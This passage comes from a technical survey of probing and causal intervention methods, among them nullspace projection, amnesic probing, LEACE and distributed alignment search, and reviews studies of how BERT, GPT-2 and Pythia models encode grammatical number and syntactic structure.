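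One round is rarely enough, because other directions may also carry some of the information. The method trains a new probe on the projected vectors, projects out its direction as well, and repeats this until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label. Each round removes one dimension for a property with two values, and can remove up to k dimensions for a property with k labels.

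One test used INLP to remove gender associations from static word vectors. Over 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at separating words with male associations from words with female ones fell from 100% to 49.3%. Removing ten of the learned directions lowered accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten directions chosen by hand, such as the difference between "he" and "she", lowered it only to 80.7%. A network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy after all 35 rounds, because INLP removes only what a linear classifier can detect.

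### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues applied this method to BERT-base. They erased a property from the last layer's vectors, then used BERT's output layer to predict words from the altered vectors. If BERT needs the property to predict words, accuracy should fall.

The experiments covered six properties of a word: its coarse part-of-speech tag (12 labels), its fine part-of-speech tag (45), the label of its link to its governor (41), its named-entity label (19), whether it begins a phrase, and whether it ends one. Each experiment was run twice, once with the word visible in the input and once with it masked.

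Accuracy could also fall because the erasure damages the vectors in general, so they added two controls. In the first, they removed the same number of random directions. In the second, they gave the correct label back as a small additional vector and retrained the output layer. If the erasure removed only the property, this should restore accuracy. They call the second control a selectivity control, which is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's selectivity.

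The table shows the results for masked words. The bracketed numbers in the probe column are the accuracy of always guessing the most common label, and the last four columns give BERT's word-prediction accuracy.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe | Before | After erasure | After random removal | Label given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 820 | 71.2 (11.4) | 57.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 20.5 |
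| Fine part of speech | 675 | 78.3 (13.2) | 57.0 | 6.0 | 24.7 | 59.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 240 | 84.4 (31.8) | 57.0 | 33.3 | 54.6 | 66.5 |
| Named entity | 95 | 90.7 (86.1) | 57.7 | 48.4 | 56.9 | 60.4 |
| Phrase start | 35 | 85.5 (59.3) | 57.7 | 56.9 | 57.5 | 61.0 |
| Phrase end | 52 | 83.2 (58.5) | 57.7 | 56.2 | 57.3 | 60.8 |

Coarse part of speech is the property BERT most clearly uses. Erasing it lowers performance by 24 points, while removing the same number of random directions lowers it by about 2. The result for dependency labels is uninformative because erasing them meant removing 820 directions, more than the 768 dimensions of the vectors. Nothing was left, so the random removal did exactly the same damage.

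The selectivity control is easier to pass than it looks, because it gives BERT the correct part of speech of a hidden word, which BERT didn't originally have. This extra information is why accuracy ends up above its original level, and it could compensate for damage to other properties.

The kinds of errors BERT made are better evidence that the erasure affected the property it targeted. Erasing coarse part of speech cut BERT's accuracy from 82% to 17% on determiners and from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. BERT often predicted content words in place of function words, such as "rotate" for "and" or "final" for "a". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, a tagger classed BERT's prediction as a noun or verb 200 times before the erasure and 3,982 times after it.

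### Does probe accuracy track the effect?

Elazar and his co-authors conclude that a property's probe accuracy does not indicate how important the property is for word prediction. When the words were visible, the rank correlation between the two was close to zero (p = 0.87).

That figure is weaker evidence than it seems. It is based on raw accuracy, and named entities rank first at 93.5% even though always guessing the most common label would score 86.1%. Ranking the six properties by the probe's gain over that baseline instead gives a correlation of 0.77 with the loss in word prediction, though six properties are too few to establish a relation either way. Also, the more directions were removed, the larger the loss, from 738 directions for dependency labels down to 22 for phrase ends. Elazar and colleagues warn against ranking properties by importance because the erasures differ so much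 in size.

A property can be easy to decode from BERT's last layer without helping the output layer predict words. Phrase boundaries are clearer evidence of this than the correlation is. When the words were visible, a probe detected phrase starts with 85.1% accuracy, against a baseline of 59.3%. Erasing phrase boundaries slightly raised word-prediction accuracy, from 94.0% to 94.2%. BERT may still use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When the researchers erased them from one layer at a time, with the word masked, the effect was largest in the middle layers.

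In the same layer-by-layer experiment, with visible words, erasing part of speech caused the greatest loss, 41 points, at layer 11. Tenney's probes, by contrast, placed part of speech in BERT's low layers. With masked words, erasing it mattered most around layer 3 and at layer 12. But erasing a property at one layer doesn't keep it out of later layers. With visible words, after an erasure at any of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy on coarse part of speech.

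### Erasing number at the noun and at the verb

BERT can guess many words without knowing their part of speech, so predicting words in general is a weak test of whether it uses part of speech. Lasri and colleagues chose the agreement task because no model can solve it without grammatical number. They tested BERT-base on Linzen's Wikipedia sentences and applied INLP to one word in one layer, either the subject noun or the masked verb. In "The boy that holds the keys [mask] to the movies", they would erase number from the vector for "boy" or from the vector at the masked position, and leave the other vectors alone.

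Before erasing anything, they trained linear probes on every layer. For subject nouns, the probes removed nearly all uncertainty about number in every layer, as measured by V-information. At the masked verb, number was necessarily absent from layer 0 and almost fully decodable by the middle layers. On this evidence alone, the noun's vector would look equally important in every layer, and the verb's in every layer from about layer 7 up.

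The table shows how far accuracy on the agreement task fell after each erasure, in percentage points.

| Layer | Number erased at the noun | Number erased at the masked verb |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 27–32 | 0–1 |
| 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 11 | 0 | 33 |
| 12 | 0 | 23 |

Erasing grammatical number at the noun lowers agreement performance up to layer 8, while erasing it at the verb does so only from layer 9 on. By layer 9, information about number has reached the verb's position, and the noun's copy no longer matters for agreement, even though a probe can still read it there almost perfectly. Number is also decodable at the verb in layer 7, but erasing it there doesn't lower performance, because later layers can still obtain it from other words. In these layers, INLP removed between 13 and 70 directions. Removing as many random directions lowered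 performance by at most 1 point.

The large losses show that BERT relies on a linear encoding of number for this task. Lasri and his co-authors call such an encoding functional. The zero loss for the noun's vector at layer 10 shows that number there plays no part in choosing the verb. BERT could still use it for something else, such as predicting a pronoun, so an encoding is functional or spurious only with respect to a task.

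### Separate encodings for nouns and verbs

BERT seems to encode number differently for nouns and verbs, even though a single probe trained on both together also decoded number almost perfectly. When separate probes were trained on nouns and verbs, their weights gave directions for number that were roughly opposite in the first six layers and mostly at right angles in later ones.

Lasri and colleagues tested this by applying each set of projections to the other kind of word. Projections trained on verbs did not hurt agreement when applied to the noun, and projections trained on nouns had almost no effect at the masked verb. Projections trained on the mixture affected the noun but did little at the verb. BERT therefore uses separate encodings for nouns and verbs, and the probe that worked for both was a poor indicator of what BERT uses at the verb.

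One of their side results looks like a real example of a spurious encoding, similar to coordinate b in the toy model. In the lower layers, a probe trained on verbs systematically gave the wrong number for nouns. A probe that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right, so the nouns' number can be read along the verb direction. Yet erasing the information that verb probes read from the nouns left agreement intact. Lasri and his co-authors suggest that ambiguous words may explain the wrong readings, since "hit" can be a singular noun or a plural verb.

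### The route from noun to verb

To find out how number gets from the noun to the verb, Lasri and colleagues set attention weights to zero in all 12 heads of a layer. Doing this in one layer had almost no effect, so they did it over ranges of layers.

Cutting the masked verb's direct attention to the noun lowered accuracy by about 10%, and cutting it only in layers 6 to 10 had nearly the same effect. Cutting every word's attention to the noun lowered accuracy by up to about 40%, with the greatest effect in layers 2 to 8. Most of the information must therefore reach the masked position through other words. In the example sentence, "holds" could pick up the number of "boy" in one layer and pass it to the masked position in a later one.

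The cuts are less specific than the erasures. They block all information about the noun, including its meaning, so they can identify a route but not what information it carries. The erasures show that it carries number, because removing number at the same noun also damages agreement.

### Features that go together

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) argues that a probe's direction may not isolate the property it was trained to detect. Suppose a vector (x, y) encodes a noun's number in x and whether it names a person in y, each as +1 or −1. If all the singular nouns in the training data are people and all the plural ones are things, a probe for number gives both coordinates equal weight. Projecting out its direction, (1, 1), turns both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) into (0, 0). A model that reads only y then drops to chance accuracy on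 these nouns, and the researcher wrongly concludes that it was using number.

Kumar and his co-authors prove a stronger result. Even when one set of features predicts the property perfectly, a probe trained to maximise the gap between the classes will also use a correlated feature if that feature separates the examples closest to the boundary. The first projection then mixes the two kinds of information, and later rounds can't undo this. In their experiments, applying INLP to a classifier that did not use a property could lower its accuracy or make it start using the property. They name amnesic probing as one of the methods affected.

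The random control can't rule out that the loss comes from removing correlated features, because random directions rarely match one. Lasri's control, which swaps the projections trained on nouns and verbs, is better. Projections trained on verbs also remove many directions, and presumably the features correlated with number in verbs, yet they cause no loss when applied to the noun. But features correlated with number specifically in nouns could still account for part of the loss.

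### Encodings that a linear probe misses

A second objection is that INLP leaves non-linear encodings in place, as the 85% accuracy on gender showed. If accuracy falls after removal, and the controls rule out other damage, the model was using something the linear probes could detect. If accuracy doesn't fall, the model may not need the property, or it may use a non-linear encoding of it. The large losses in the agreement task are therefore safer to interpret than the small ones for phrase boundaries.

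*Shielded Representations* (2023) answers the objection with a method that projects along the gradients of a non-linear probe instead of the weights of a linear one. But no probe covers every possible encoding. *LEACE* (2023) notes that erasers designed for one family of non-linear functions have failed to generalise to others, and conjectures that it is infeasible in general to block every non-linear probe without destroying other information.

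### Smaller erasures

The third objection is that INLP damages the vectors more than necessary. Number has only two values, but INLP removed up to 70 directions to make it undecodable. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) prevents linear probes from decoding a property while changing the vectors much less. It relies on a theorem that, for the usual convex losses such as cross-entropy, no linear probe can achieve a lower average loss than a constant prediction if and only if all classes have the same average vector. This is because a linear probe's average output over the singular nouns equals its output for their average vector, so if the plural nouns have the same average vector, the probe gives both groups the same average output.

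Many transformations make the averages equal. LEACE is the one that moves the vectors least, measured by mean squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all the vectors. W rescales the space so that every direction has the same variance, P picks out the directions that correlate with the labels, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling.

In the following invented example, the first coordinate encodes number, and the second combines number with whether the noun refers to a person. The INLP probe maximises the gap between the classes.

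| Noun | Original | INLP, round 1 | INLP, round 2 | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boy | (1, 2) | (0, 2) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| key | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, −1) |
| boys | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| keys | (−1, −2) | (0, −2) | (0, 0) | (0, −1) |

After the first round of INLP, the second coordinate still indicates the grammatical number of "boy" and "keys", so INLP runs again and removes all the remaining information. LEACE makes singular and plural identical but preserves the distinction between people and things.

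On BERT-base, with 18 part-of-speech tags and visible words, LEACE reduced the number of dimensions by 17. Twenty rounds of INLP reduced it by 360, and a probe could still do better than the baseline. INLP had its greatest effect at layer 6, whereas LEACE had only mild effects up to layer 8 and its greatest at layer 11. The effect of INLP at layer 6 may therefore have come from the loss of hundreds of dimensions rather than the loss of part-of-speech information.

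*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of Elazar's experiments. The table shows how accurately BERT predicted words when they were visible. Its accuracy was 94.1% before any erasure. Each random control removes as many directions as the method to its left.

| Property | INLP | Random control | LEACE | Random control |
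|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 8.7 | 4.7 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6 | 4.9 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

For two of the three properties, removing random directions did more harm than INLP, so those INLP results are not evidence that BERT uses the properties. LEACE did more harm than its control for all three, but its effects are much smaller than INLP's. Erasing coarse part of speech with LEACE lowers accuracy by 4 points, compared with 21 for INLP. Mean projection is a simpler method that removes the differences between class averages without adjusting for correlations between dimensions. Its results were similar to LEACE's, with accuracies of 79.5%, 65.4% and 86.9%. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) had already found that one such projection removes gender from word vectors about as well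 as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbs the rest of the space less.

These experiments support Elazar's conclusion that BERT uses part of speech, but suggest that INLP overestimated how much. They tested visible words, which BERT mostly has to reproduce from its input, so they don't show how large the overestimate was for masked words.

### Erasing at every layer

Because LEACE does so little damage, researchers can apply it at every layer of a network, which stops later layers from restoring the property. The LEACE paper calls this *concept scrubbing*. Researchers fit an eraser to the first layer, apply it, compute the next layer from the altered vectors, and repeat this with a new eraser for each layer through the last.

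The test models were Llama and Pythia, two families of left-to-right language models. Scrubbing part of speech from the 7-billion-parameter Llama raised its loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. An older erasure method that doesn't adjust for correlations between features raised the loss to 3.24, so a study using only that method would have greatly overestimated the model's reliance on part of speech.

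Even LEACE may cause some general disruption when applied at every layer. Using it to remove part of speech raised the largest Pythia model's loss from 0.62 to 3.20, above the 2.66 that a model would achieve from word frequencies alone. A model that had lost only part of speech should still be able to use those frequencies.

LEACE doesn't solve the problem of correlated features either. If singular nouns are more often people, then making the singular and plural averages equal also requires changing how the vectors encode whether a noun refers to a person. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), which uses LEACE as its main eraser, discusses a variant called SPLINCE that preserves the vectors' covariance with the labels of a chosen task. It also points out that even when the averages are equal, a linear score can still tend to rank one group above the other. If three singular nouns score 1, 1 and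 −2 and three plural ones all score 0, both averages are 0, but a singular noun outranks a plural one in two thirds of the pairs.

### Measuring what an erasure removes

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) tested interventions on BERT directly. They accept that erasure can cause collateral damage, but object that earlier critics had mostly studied whether a model could learn to use a property again after fine-tuning. To interpret BERT, we need to know what an intervention does to the model without fine-tuning.

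They used the agreement task and altered the vector at the masked verb. They tried to remove the subject's grammatical number while preserving the number of the noun just before the verb, where that noun wasn't the subject, such as "keys" in "the boy with the keys". These two numbers often match in real text, so the experiment tests for the damage that Kumar and colleagues predict.

To measure the effects, they trained separate *validation probes* on data in which the two numbers were independent. An erasure is *complete* if the validation probe for the subject's number then gives singular and plural a probability of 0.5 each. If it gives one of them 0.9, the distance from an even split is 0.4, and completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. An erasure is *selective* if the other probe's probabilities stay the same. *Reliability* is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so a method can't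 score well by doing nothing.

At the last layer, with the settings that gave each method its highest reliability, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness, 0.78 for selectivity and 0.46 for reliability. RLACE, which looks for the smallest set of directions to remove, scored 0.30, 0.78 and 0.43. Both methods thus affected the nearby noun's number only moderately, which partly answers Kumar, but they did much worse at removing the target. A completeness of 0.33 means the validation probe still gave either singular or plural a probability of about 0.83 on average.

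This doesn't necessarily mean that the vectors still encoded the subject's number. The completeness score measures how confident the probe is, whether or not it is right. A probe that predicted "singular" with certainty for every erased vector would give a completeness of 0, even though its predictions contained no information. Canby and colleagues raise the related concern that the validation probes were never trained on erased vectors, which no English sentence could have produced because the subject always has a number.

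They think this problem affects erasure in general. Changing the subject's number instead of removing it avoids the problem, because a matching sentence exists, with "boys" in place of "boy". The best method of this kind reused INLP's probes and reached a completeness of 1.00 and a reliability of 0.83. However, *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that more powerful interventions may do more damage to other properties. In Canby's tests, the non-linear methods for changing number scored no higher than 0.40 for selectivity at the last layer.

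## Changing a property to see whether the predictions follow

Erasing a property that a model uses should make its predictions worse, but almost any other damage to the vectors will do the same. Changing the property's value is a more specific test, because we can predict which way the output should move if the model uses the property. If BERT uses the subject's number to choose the verb, changing the encoded number from singular to plural should make "go" more probable than "goes" in "The boy that holds the keys [mask] to the movies". In the earlier toy model, setting coordinate a to 0 reduced the model to chance, while reversing its sign made it choose the wrong form every time. General damage is unlikely to do that, because a model with no information about number should still be right about half the time.

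Researchers call such an edit a counterfactual intervention because the new vector represents what the model might have computed if the property had been different. Many of the methods keep a probe fixed and change the vector until the probe predicts the other value.

### Correcting an LSTM at the subject

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, tried this on Gulordava's LSTM language model shortly before BERT appeared. They trained probes to predict the main verb's number from the LSTM's internal state. In sentences where the LSTM later chose the wrong verb form, the probes were already less accurate at the subject, before the LSTM had read an attractor. The researchers therefore intervened at the subject.

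The researchers paused the LSTM after the subject and applied four probes, one for each of the two kinds of internal state in each of its two layers. They compared the probes' predictions with the correct number, adjusted the states slightly to reduce the error, and let the LSTM read the rest of the sentence. Its accuracy on agreement rose from 78.1% to 85.4% for natural sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% for nonsense ones. The test set has only 41 natural sentences and 369 nonsense ones, so the gains are 3 and 18 more correct answers.

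In one example, which begins "An official estimate issued in 2003", the LSTM originally scored the wrong verb form, "suggest", slightly above "suggests" (−5.70 against −5.75 on a logarithmic scale). After the edit, "suggest" scored −6.44 and "suggests" −5.69. The edit hardly changed the scores of the other words in the sentence, and it made little difference to how well the LSTM predicted text overall on a small corpus.

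Damage to its states could hardly have improved the LSTM's accuracy, so the improvement is good evidence that the LSTM uses at least part of the information the probes detect. But Giulianelli and colleagues always moved the states towards the correct grammatical number, and didn't test whether moving them towards the wrong one would cause errors.

### Switching the parse of an ambiguous sentence

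Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, used the same idea to change a whole parse tree in BERT. They chose sentences with two valid readings, such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog [mask] falling". The missing word is "were" if the woman saw both of them falling, and "was" if the sentence consists of two clauses, "The woman saw the boy" and "the dog was falling". In the plural reading, "and" joins "boy" and "dog", so they are one link apart in the dependency tree. In the singular reading, they are three links apart, on a path through "saw" and "falling".

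The researchers took the vectors from one layer of BERT and calculated the structural probe's loss for one of the two trees. This loss measures the mismatch between the probe's distances and the tree's. Training a probe reduces the loss by adjusting the probe's weights. The researchers instead kept the weights fixed and adjusted the vectors in small steps along the gradient, until the loss had not improved for 5,000 steps in a row. They then put the new vectors back into BERT and used the remaining layers to predict the masked word.

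Suppose the vectors have two coordinates and the probe reads only the first. It places "boy" at 0 and "dog" at x = 1.2, so the squared distance between them is 1.44. The singular reading requires 3. If "boy" stays at 0, the loss is 3 − x², which falls at a rate of 2x as x increases. A step of 0.1 times this rate moves "dog" to 1.2 + 0.24 = 1.44, and another moves it to 1.44 + 0.288 ≈ 1.73. The squared distance is now about 2.99, close to the target of 3. The second coordinate hasn't changed, because the probe doesn't read it.

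The method worked on BERT-large with distance probes, and the effects were clearest with a three-layer non-linear probe. Edits towards the plural reading in layers 6 to 14, among others, significantly raised the probability of plural verbs. In layers 4 to 21, these edits raised that probability more than edits towards the singular reading did.

Results were similar for "When the dog scratched the vet [mask] ran". The vet is the one who ran if the masked word is an adverb such as "immediately", but is the object of "scratched" if the word is "she". In layers 5 to 19, editing towards the reading in which the vet ran made adverbs more likely than editing towards the other reading did.

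Attackers can use similar gradient steps to fool an image classifier with changes too small for people to notice, so these edits might be fooling BERT in the same way. Tucker and colleagues reply that their edits only choose between two valid readings. A stronger answer seems to be that each step reduces the probe's loss without access to BERT's output, so the search doesn't favour edits that happen to change the prediction.

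These results support the claim that BERT uses something like tree distance, at least in these patterns. But the evidence covers few kinds of sentence. The 243 sentences of the first type all follow one template, with three choices for each of five words.

Probes for depth scored well on parsed text, but editing vectors through them didn't shift the verb consistently. The method also had little effect on a BERT model that others had fine-tuned to answer questions. In one test, the model was given "The smart women and rich men who were desperate bribed the judge" and asked which people were desperate. The edits changed the tree that the probe recovered from the vectors, but the model's answers hardly depended on which tree the researchers had chosen. The researchers suggested that this model may not use the syntactic information that the probes detect.

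### When a vector contains two copies

*When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022) offers another explanation for such negative results. If a model encodes a property twice, a probe may rely on one copy while the model uses the other. An edit guided by the probe then leaves the model's copy intact, so the property looks unused.

The toy model has this problem because a and b both encode number, but only a affects the output. A probe with hidden layers starts from random weights and could end up relying mostly on b, which predicts number as well as a does. Editing a singular subject through such a probe would change b to −1 but leave a at +1, so the probability of the singular verb would stay at 0.88.

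The paper's remedy is to apply dropout to the probe's input, which hides random parts of the vector during training. Suppose each training step hides either a or b. A probe with weights 0 and 2 needs 0.18 bits per label if the step hides a but 1 bit if it hides b, for an average of 0.59. A probe with weights 1 and 1 always needs 0.45 bits, so training favours it. Editing through this probe changes both coordinates:

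| Probe's weights on a and b | Vector after the edit | Probability of the singular verb |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | (1, −1) | 0.88 |
| 1 and 1 | (−1, −1) | 0.12 |

To test whether BERT's vectors are redundant in this way, the researchers split each vector from layer 4 of BERT-base into two halves and estimated how much information each half contained about a word's depth in the tree. The estimates were 2.2 and 2.6 nats for the halves (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and 2.7 for the whole vector. If the halves contained different information, the total would be 4.8. This overlap is unsurprising given the information-theoretic argument about probing, since half a vector may be enough to identify the sentence. But the estimates come from a network trained on limited data, so they suggest that depth is easy to extract from either half.

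With dropout, editing through depth probes clearly affected BERT's choice between singular and plural verbs. It also affected the question-answering model in all three types of sentence tested, though more weakly in two. Without dropout, the depth probes had smaller effects than at any dropout rate the researchers tried. Dropout made the probes slightly worse at predicting trees, so better parsing doesn't explain the larger effects.

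The edits could even improve the question-answering model. In "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green. What was green?", the singular verb "was" shows that the answer is the cabinet. Editing the vectors at layer 4 towards the correct parse made the model answer more of these questions correctly.

Edits made with the probes had almost no effect on two BERT models fine-tuned for natural language inference. One of the models was trained on examples designed to discourage shortcuts, and was 99% accurate on a set of difficult test sentences. On the ambiguous sentences, both models always predicted that the first sentence implied the second, and no edit shifted the probabilities by more than 1 point. So dropout doesn't produce an effect in every model.

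Dropout makes researchers less likely to miss an encoding the model uses, but it also encourages the probe to rely on everything that helps predict the tree, including features that merely tend to occur with a certain structure. An edit through such a probe may change those features as well, so Kumar's objection to erasure also applies here.

### Unfinished parses in GPT-2

A left-to-right model predicts the next word without seeing the rest of the sentence. After "Even though the band left the party", "the party" is the subject of a new clause if the text continues with "went on", but the object of "left" if a different subject follows. Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, tested whether GPT-2 encodes parses of unfinished sentences and uses them to predict what comes next.

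They trained three probes to predict the steps of a parser that builds the tree word by word. Two keep the unfinished pieces of the tree on a stack, a list from which the parser can take only the top items. One of the two uses distances and depths, as Hewitt and Manning's probes do, and the other is a small network that reads the vectors of the words heading the top two pieces. The third probe has no stack.

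Eisape and colleagues then edited GPT-2's vectors towards one parse or the other. Only edits through the small network with a stack made the matching continuation more probable, and they did so in several layers of both the smallest and the largest GPT-2. The researchers describe these effects as small in absolute terms. The probabilities of continuations that fit both parses or neither also changed, in ways that were harder to interpret.

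The distance-based probe succeeded on BERT but failed on GPT-2. GPT-2 may still use tree distance, because the failure could have come from the fixed formula that the probe used to turn distances into parsing steps.

### Moving a verb into a relative clause

In "The skater the officers love [mask] happy", the masked verb should agree with "skater" because the relative clause "the officers love" ends before it. If BERT wrongly encoded the verb as part of the clause, it should tend to make the verb agree with "officers". Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) tested this prediction in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*.

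The AlterRep method used nullspace projection to find eight directions that separate words inside relative clauses from words outside them. The training sentences were all in the past tense, where verbs such as "welcomed" have the same form in the singular and the plural, so the directions were unlikely to encode the verb's number. AlterRep then moved the masked verb's vector along these directions instead of removing them from it.

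Suppose there is one such direction, the first coordinate, which is positive for words inside a clause and negative for words outside. The masked verb's vector is (−0.5, 2). To encode the verb as inside, AlterRep reverses the sign of the first coordinate and multiplies it by 4, which gives (2, 2). To encode the verb more strongly as outside, AlterRep multiplies the first coordinate by 4 without reversing its sign, which gives (−2, 2). The second coordinate stays the same in both cases.

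BERT-base originally gave the wrong verb form about 8% of the combined probability of "is" and "are". Encoding the verb as inside the clause raised this share by up to 14 percentage points, with the largest effect at layer 7. Encoding it as outside lowered the share by at most 2 points, but there was little room for improvement. In sentences where the wrong form was originally more probable, the same edit lowered its share by up to 16 points.

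Several other results also matched the grammatical theory. The edits made no significant difference when the nouns had the same number or when the sentence had no relative clause. Edits along random directions didn't produce the predicted pattern. Directions learned from one kind of relative clause also affected agreement across other kinds, though less strongly, so BERT's encoding of the boundary must be partly shared between kinds.

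Probes could detect the clause boundary in every layer of BERT-base, but only edits in the middle layers, roughly 5 to 8, had the expected effect on its predictions. In Lasri's erasure experiments, grammatical number at the masked position mattered only from layer 9 on. BERT may use the boundary in the middle layers to determine which noun the verb should agree with, but this is only a hypothesis because the two studies used different sentences and methods.

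Even at layer 7, the wrong verb form got only about 22% of the probability. If agreement depended entirely on the encoding that AlterRep changes, the wrong form should have become more probable than the right one. BERT may also encode the boundary elsewhere in the same vector or in the vectors of other words, or it may rely partly on something else. Ravfogel and colleagues also warn that AlterRep changes only linear encodings, so a layer where it has no effect could still use a non-linear one.

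### Vectors that no sentence produces

All of these edits can create vectors that BERT would never compute from a sentence. AlterRep quadruples eight components of a vector, and editing one of two copies leaves the two inconsistent. BERT's later layers may respond to such vectors in ways that don't reflect how the model normally works. In the 2022 study, when Tucker and colleagues edited the vectors furthest, the edits made with the highest-dropout probes began to make answers worse. They suspected that these vectors were too unlike the model's usual ones.

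This is a serious problem for negative results and for small effects without a clear direction, but a weaker objection to the main positive results. Unusual vectors could easily disrupt BERT's predictions, but there is no obvious reason why they would make "were" more likely after an edit towards one parse and "was" more likely after an edit towards the other. They would also be unlikely to affect agreement only when the two nouns differ in number.

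The edits may still change more than the researchers intend. Canby and colleagues found that non-linear methods for changing one noun's number were poor at preserving another's. The three-layer probes in the 2021 study may have a similar problem. Ambiguous sentences reduce the risk, since both versions start from the same words, but researchers would need to check what else the edit changed.

One way to get more realistic values is to take them from another sentence. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, built a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks for this purpose. In one pair, "The author near the senators" calls for "is" and "The authors near the senators" calls for "are". If b and s are the vectors from the first and second sentence, and a is a direction of length 1, the edited vector is

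b + (s·a − b·a) a

With a = (1, 0), b = (1, 3) and s = (−1, 5), the result is (−1, 3). The first coordinate comes from s, the vector for the second sentence, and the other coordinate is unchanged from b. The model computes this new value itself, though its combination with the rest of the vector may still be new.

### Directions trained to change the output

Arora and colleagues used this edit to compare several ways of choosing the direction. One uses the weights of a linear probe. Another, *distributed alignment search* (DAS), trains the direction so that the edit makes the model predict the second sentence's continuation.

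They measured the effect as a log odds ratio. If "is" is four times as probable as "are" before the edit, and "are" is four times as probable as "is" after it, the odds have changed by a factor of 16, so the effect is ln 16 ≈ 2.77. An edit that doesn't change the odds scores 0. The table shows averages over all the tasks for three of the Pythia models.

| Model's parameters | DAS, effect | Linear probe, effect | DAS, minus control | Linear probe, minus control |
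|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.84 | 1.38 |
| 410 million | 10.24 | 3.69 | 3.96 | 4.20 |
| 6.9 billion | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.48 | 3.79 |

Random directions had an effect of at most 0.05, so directions from linear probes clearly change the models' grammatical predictions, even though the probes were not trained on those predictions. DAS directions have a much larger effect.

The control shows how much of that larger effect comes from the search itself. It resembles Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. Instead of "is" and "are", the edit has to make the model predict "dog" for one kind of sentence and "give" for the other. No grammatical mechanism connects a singular subject to "dog", yet DAS could often find a direction that produced these words. After the researchers subtracted the effect on the control, DAS did slightly worse than the linear probe on the 410-million model and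 much worse on the largest. (The difference can exceed the original effect because the effect on the control can be negative.)

DAS also found effects in a model with random weights, which can't have learned any grammar. The model still computes different vectors for "author" and "authors", and these differences affect its output in arbitrary ways. DAS adjusts hundreds of numbers as it searches, so it can find a direction that exploits these differences. A large DAS effect therefore shows that changing the vector along a direction can control the output, but not that the model normally uses that direction.

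DAS and probe directions largely agreed on where in the sentence the edits mattered, which makes those results more credible. In "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", the word "No" allows the sentence to continue with "any". The one-billion-parameter Pythia model passed this information through "that" and "has" to "landed" before using it. Earlier in training, it had passed the information directly to the position where it makes the prediction. Lasri's attention experiments also found an indirect route between subject and verb in BERT.

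Testing a direction on constructions that weren't used to find it further guards against artefacts. Boguraev and Mahowald (2026), in *Causal Drawbridges*, did this with sentences like "I know what she smiled at", where "what" stands for the missing object of "smiled at". Linguists call the place of the missing object a gap. When "and" joins two verbs, a gap after the second often sounds wrong, as in "I know what he hates art and loves", but people accept "I know what he looked down and saw". Across 25 language models, people's ratings of such sentences correlated at 0.54 to 0.80 with how strongly the models predicted a gap.

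Boguraev and Mahowald trained DAS directions in three of the models, using only simple questions such as "I saw what she got". They then applied these directions to sentences with two joined verbs, and the edits had a stronger effect where the models more strongly expected a gap. They conclude that the models use their ordinary mechanism for gaps in these sentences too, and that certain combinations of verbs partly block it.

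The transfer to new constructions is hard to explain as an artefact of the search. The correlation is less conclusive, because the measure of the edit's effect includes the relative probabilities the model gave the continuations before the edit. A sentence where the model already gave a gap a high probability may therefore score higher even if the edit works equally well on every sentence.

### Single coordinates and attention links

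In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) searched seven language models for single vector coordinates ("units") that grammar depends on. For each of the 67 sets of sentence pairs in BLiMP, they selected the 1% of units that differed most in magnitude between acceptable and unacceptable sentences. Setting these units to zero lowered accuracy on new pairs from the same set by an average of 7.61 points, compared with 1.68 points for random units.

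Models varied widely around this average, from 0.76 points in DeepSeek to 20.91 in Gemma. Pairs of sets that tested subject-verb agreement shared 40% of their units on average, while a subject-verb set and one from another category shared 9%. Different types of agreement, such as subject-verb and determiner-noun, also shared units.

This method removes information instead of changing it, so it has the weaknesses of erasure. Also, a unit that differs between correct and incorrect sentences might respond to the error and carry no information about grammatical number. To distinguish these possibilities, one could replace the units' values with those from a sentence with the other number and check whether the preferred verb changes.

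Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small models on a task where they knew exactly what the models had to keep track of. The models had two layers, each with one attention head, and learned to predict sequences of nested brackets of at least 20 types. To close a bracket correctly, a model needs to know the most recently opened bracket that is still open, called the "top of the stack". The researchers also considered depth (the number of open brackets) and distance in the tree that the brackets form. In "( { } )", the depths after each bracket are 1, 2, 1 and 0.

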